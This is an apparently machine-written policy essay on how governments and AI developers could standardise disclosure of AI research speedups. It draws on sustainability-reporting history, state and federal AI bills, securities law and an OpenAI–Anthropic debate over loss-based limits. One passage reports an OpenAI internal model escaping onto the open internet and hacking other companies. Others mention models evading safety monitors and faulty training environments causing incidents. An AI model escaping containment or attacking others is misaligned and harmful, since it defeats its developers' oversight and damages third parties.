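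The ISSB shows that a new standard can save a lot of time by reusing old ones. It began work in 2021 and published its first two standards in June 2023, and IOSCO endorsed them a month later. By June 2025, the IFRS Foundation counted 36 jurisdictions that had adopted or used the standards or were finalising steps to introduce them. The ISSB moved this fast because it took its emissions method from the GHG Protocol and its industry metrics from SASB, and because it belonged to a foundation that regulators already trusted.

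### What enforcement adds

Adopting a standard on paper may change little. Hans Christensen, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz tested this in *Mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement* (2013). Earlier research had found that shares became easier to trade after countries made international financial reporting standards (IFRS) compulsory, and had often credited the standards, but some countries had tightened their enforcement of company reporting at the same time.

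Christensen, Hail and Leuz separated the effect of new accounting standards from the effect of changes in enforcement by comparing countries that made both changes with countries that only switched standards. Their measures of liquidity included the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share, which tends to narrow when traders worry less that others know more than they do. Across all countries, the new standards had little effect on liquidity. It improved mainly in five European countries that had also made substantial changes to enforcement: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Countries with strong legal systems but no such change saw little benefit. Liquidity improved by similar amounts for the shares of companies that went through the enforcement change without switching standards at the same time.

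Five countries are not many, and liquidity is only an indirect sign of better information. The study also can't show that enforcement would work as well without a decent standard to enforce. New enforcement can also fail, as it did in Germany, where a new review panel didn't stop the fraud at Wirecard and the government later gave the panel's work to the financial regulator. Still, the results suggest that developers' figures won't become reliable just because everyone has agreed to use the same definitions.

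Compulsory reporting can also change what companies do. In *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (2021), Benedikt Downar and colleagues studied a British rule that made listed companies include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports from 2013. The EU's emissions trading system already required verified figures for each of the companies' plants, so the researchers could compare emissions before and after the rule, using other European companies as a control group. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to that group, with no significant change in gross margins.

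The study used verified plant data, so the fall can't simply reflect a change in how companies filled in their annual reports. Much of the information was already public, so it apparently mattered that investors now saw it in a prominent place under the company's own name. Everyone agrees that lower emissions are better, but a published research speedup could make a developer more cautious if regulators are watching or encourage it to race if investors are.

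### Sustainability reporting in late 2026

Governments can impose reporting duties and also withdraw them. Australia's largest companies have had to report under climate rules based on the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) standards since 2025, and Japan's largest listed companies must do the same for financial years ending in March 2027. The United Kingdom published its own versions of the standards in February 2026, for voluntary use at first.

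The EU, by contrast, has narrowed its reporting law. The original version would have covered roughly 50,000 companies, but in February 2026 the EU limited it to those with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million, excluding the great majority. It also dropped its plan to raise the level of assurance from limited to reasonable. In the United States, the SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024, suspended it when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later.

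California kept its law, SB 253, which covers companies that do business in the state and have revenue above $1 billion. The state's Air Resources Board set 10 August 2026 as the first deadline for reporting direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy. Reporting of value-chain emissions starts in 2027. The board had promised not to penalise companies for incomplete first reports if they made a good-faith effort, and it let them use data they were already collecting.

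For AI, California's approach looks safer than the EU's. The EU began with a very long list of disclosures, and companies' complaints about the burden helped undo much of the system. A short first report with light penalties gives opponents less to attack. But developers should not be able to limit their reports to "data they were already collecting" for long, since each developer collects different data.

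### What AI laws ask about internal research

California's other relevant law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those risks to the state's emergency services office every three months, unless they arrange another schedule.

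New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it send the EU's AI Office confidential reports on their most capable models, and research automation is among the capabilities they should consider when looking for risks. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only inside the company may go unnoticed for a long time.

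None of the three requires developers to report a speedup. According to the Washington think tank IFP, the two state laws require no disclosures specific to automated research, and neither would have forced OpenAI to reveal the July incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked other companies.

SB 53 may still apply indirectly. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer follows its own framework. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework sets a threshold for research speed could therefore break the law by misstating how close it is to that threshold.

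The law's computing threshold is already becoming outdated. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that it used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms had contributed more than outsiders assumed. The law presumably still covers Anthropic as a company if it has trained any model above the threshold, but on these figures most of its 2026 models would not count as frontier models. A state agency must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but this helps only if legislators act on the recommendations.

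Several bills in Congress would go further:

| Bill | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June 2026 | Reports on internal models that can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research | How much acceleration is material |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours | Whether the summaries include research speed |
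| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model | How to treat research with models it never releases |
| Human Control Over AI Act, planned | A ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Which uses of AI in research count as self-improvement |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills with the draft SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned ban, which would carry criminal penalties.

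The incident bill comes closest to requiring developers to report acceleration, but its wording shows why a standard should come first. One developer might consider an uplift of 1.3 material, while another might not report until uplift reaches 2. The bill also applies to abilities that a model shows "when unprompted". Taken literally, this could exclude agents that do research when a researcher tells them to, which is how developers mostly use them. A ban would make such definitions matter much more, and developers would be more tempted to relabel work.

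The White House has relied on agreement instead. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that leading AI companies accepted voluntary standards in September, including independent audits, and that President Trump planned a ten-person oversight board. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's "SI Force" (for super intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI) has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The auditors still have no agreed criteria for research speed.

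### Voluntary figures and conditional duties

Companies have made their own proposals. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* put forward three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026) notes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic published its methods so that rivals could copy them. Anthropic also planned to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to check the figures.

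Anthropic called computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to research, but that autumn it removed the division of computing between safety and capabilities from METR's review. When reporting is voluntary, a developer can withdraw a figure whenever publishing it becomes awkward.

IFP nevertheless recommends leaving such metrics voluntary. It wants developers to publish a long list, including how much computing goes to experiments that AI designed and how often people review each type of task, but would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblowers and the documents that set out how models should behave. It considers the commercial objections manageable because most leading companies probably know the general technical facts already and the public interest in company figures is very strong. That is a good argument for publishing, but it also weakens the case against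 a mandate, because a law that ended secrecy would do little damage if the secrecy is mostly unnecessary.

The better argument against a mandate is that nobody yet knows which metrics are worth having, and a law could lock in poor ones. A conditional duty would avoid most of this problem. A developer would have to give the standard figure alongside its own only if it advertised a speedup or used one in its safety framework. Regulation G already works like this for adjusted profits. But a developer could avoid the duty by keeping quiet, so governments would still need confidential reports from companies that publish nothing.

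### A speedup statement in a prospectus

Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold appears in a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, which gives it a different legal status from the company's blog posts. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one needed to keep it from misleading readers. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can also be liable unless they investigated with reasonable care.

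This gives several people outside the research team a reason to ask where a speedup figure came from. If the company named METR as the expert behind a figure, it would also need METR's written consent, and METR would share liability for that part of the document. METR might well refuse, since it is a non-profit that works without payment.

A US statute normally protects companies' forecasts if they come with proper warnings, but it excludes forecasts made in initial public offerings. The word "may" is also risky, because courts have allowed investors to sue over warnings that something could happen when it already had. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. If the company's internal analysis had clearly shown the same, "may imminently meet" would be hard to defend. But the phrase may be fair if the analysis was inconclusive, which seems at least as likely given METR's range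 of estimates.

A lawsuit could also uncover evidence that voluntary assessments cannot. Once a case gets far enough, investors' lawyers can demand internal documents, perhaps including some of what Anthropic removed from METR's report, though a court might keep the documents confidential.

Securities law alone does not produce comparable figures. It punishes false numbers more readily than missing ones, so lawyers tend to prefer careful wording to a central estimate with a range. Developers that sell no securities to the public also don't have to file securities disclosures. Listed companies, however, must update their risk warnings in annual and quarterly reports when the risks change materially. A regulator that wanted a speedup figure every quarter could build on this schedule.

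### Negotiating a yardstick for progress

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing publicly about what a common measure should be. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare their models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's own results. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

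Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a huge collection of documents. The model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

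Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lower loss is better, as is lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to loss as the basis for a limit. His main evidence was OpenAI's own data, set beside scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures below are as Faisal reports them:

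| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models differ mainly in their reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and is not captured by loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable.

Kaplan's other two objections, summarised in 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), concern incentives. A developer could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and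 there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

The two companies' loss figures are not comparable anyway, because each company tests on its own text and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 600. One splits the passage into 250 tokens, so its loss per token is 2.4 and its perplexity is about 11. The other splits it into 200 tokens, so its loss per token is 3.0 and its perplexity is about 20. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Using the same text is harder, because a published test passage soon ends up in training data. A neutral body could keep a secret collection of text and test every developer's models on it.

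Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same developer. This would work fairly well for a progress speedup, because units cancel in a ratio. If one developer's loss used to fall by 0.02 a year and now falls by 0.04, its speedup is 2. A rival whose units are half as large would record the same progress as 0.04 and 0.08, and also get 2.

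OpenAI's curve shows why even this ratio can mislead. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved sharply by GPT-6.2. Dividing the recent rate of improvement by the earlier one would give an enormous speedup, because the earlier rate is close to zero. But OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those years through reinforcement learning. The curve itself may also be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and tested the models on only a small amount of text.

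Kaplan proposed tracking three more things instead of setting a single limit: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last has no agreed measure, so adding it to the list leaves the hardest part of the negotiation for later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also thinks that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

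The exchange still led two rivals to publish, within twelve days, data they had long kept secret, and each could point out flaws in the other's choice of measure. But each favoured a measure it already had. The choice of index can also affect the result. As of August 2026, according to IFP, Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup. The companies could negotiate the rules together, but someone else should run the tests.

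### Rules for research that changes every few months

Ordinary standard-setting would be too slow. Trellis' *What's next* reports that the GHG Protocol spent five years on its standard for land use and carbon removal. In 2026, members of ISO, the international standards body, failed to approve the first draft of a net-zero standard, and its committees then had more than 5,000 comments to address. If the pace of AI progress has doubled, five years would bring as much progress as ten did before. By the time a committee finished writing rules based on the coding agents of 2026, the kind of research they covered might no longer exist.

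An interim standard could be ready much sooner, but interim rules tend to last. In 2004 the IASB issued IFRS 4, a temporary standard for insurance contracts that let insurers keep many of their different national methods while the IASB developed a permanent one. The replacement, IFRS 17, took effect in 2023. Until then, investors had to compare insurers using figures that could rest on different methods.

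A sunset date would put pressure on the people writing the replacement. Twelve months seems about right for AI, since a shorter period would leave little time to check anything. But if the whole standard lapsed on that date, a developer that disliked it could escape it just by delaying the next version. Only the calculation methods should therefore expire, not the duty to report. If nobody agreed on a new method in time, developers would keep using the old one and mark every figure as out of date.

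Frequent revision of the standard makes it harder to compare figures over time. Developers can reduce this problem by calculating their figures under both the old and new versions for one quarter. Suppose a developer's labour uplift in that quarter is 2.3 under the old rules and 2.6 under the new ones, so the new figure is 1.13 times as high. If the developer reports 3.0 a year later, the old rules would have given roughly 2.65. This conversion becomes less reliable as the work changes, so developers should still restate old figures where the data still exist.

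A small compulsory part would also need fewer revisions. The first version could require agent hours and human hours spent on research, the date and index score of each major model, and the name of the newest model that staff use. Developers already have most of these records, and later methods can use them even if the first formulas are poor. Labour uplift could stay optional until developers agree on the survey questions and how to measure the division of working time.

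A core this small would miss a lot, including most of what makes an agent hour valuable. Developers might also treat it as all they need to publish. But missing records are harder to fix later than a missing formula, since nobody can go back and log last year's agent hours. Legislators could make the core compulsory and leave the rest to a technical body that can revise it every year. They should not copy the timetable in California's emissions law, which provides for a review of its accounting standard starting in 2033 and every five years after that.
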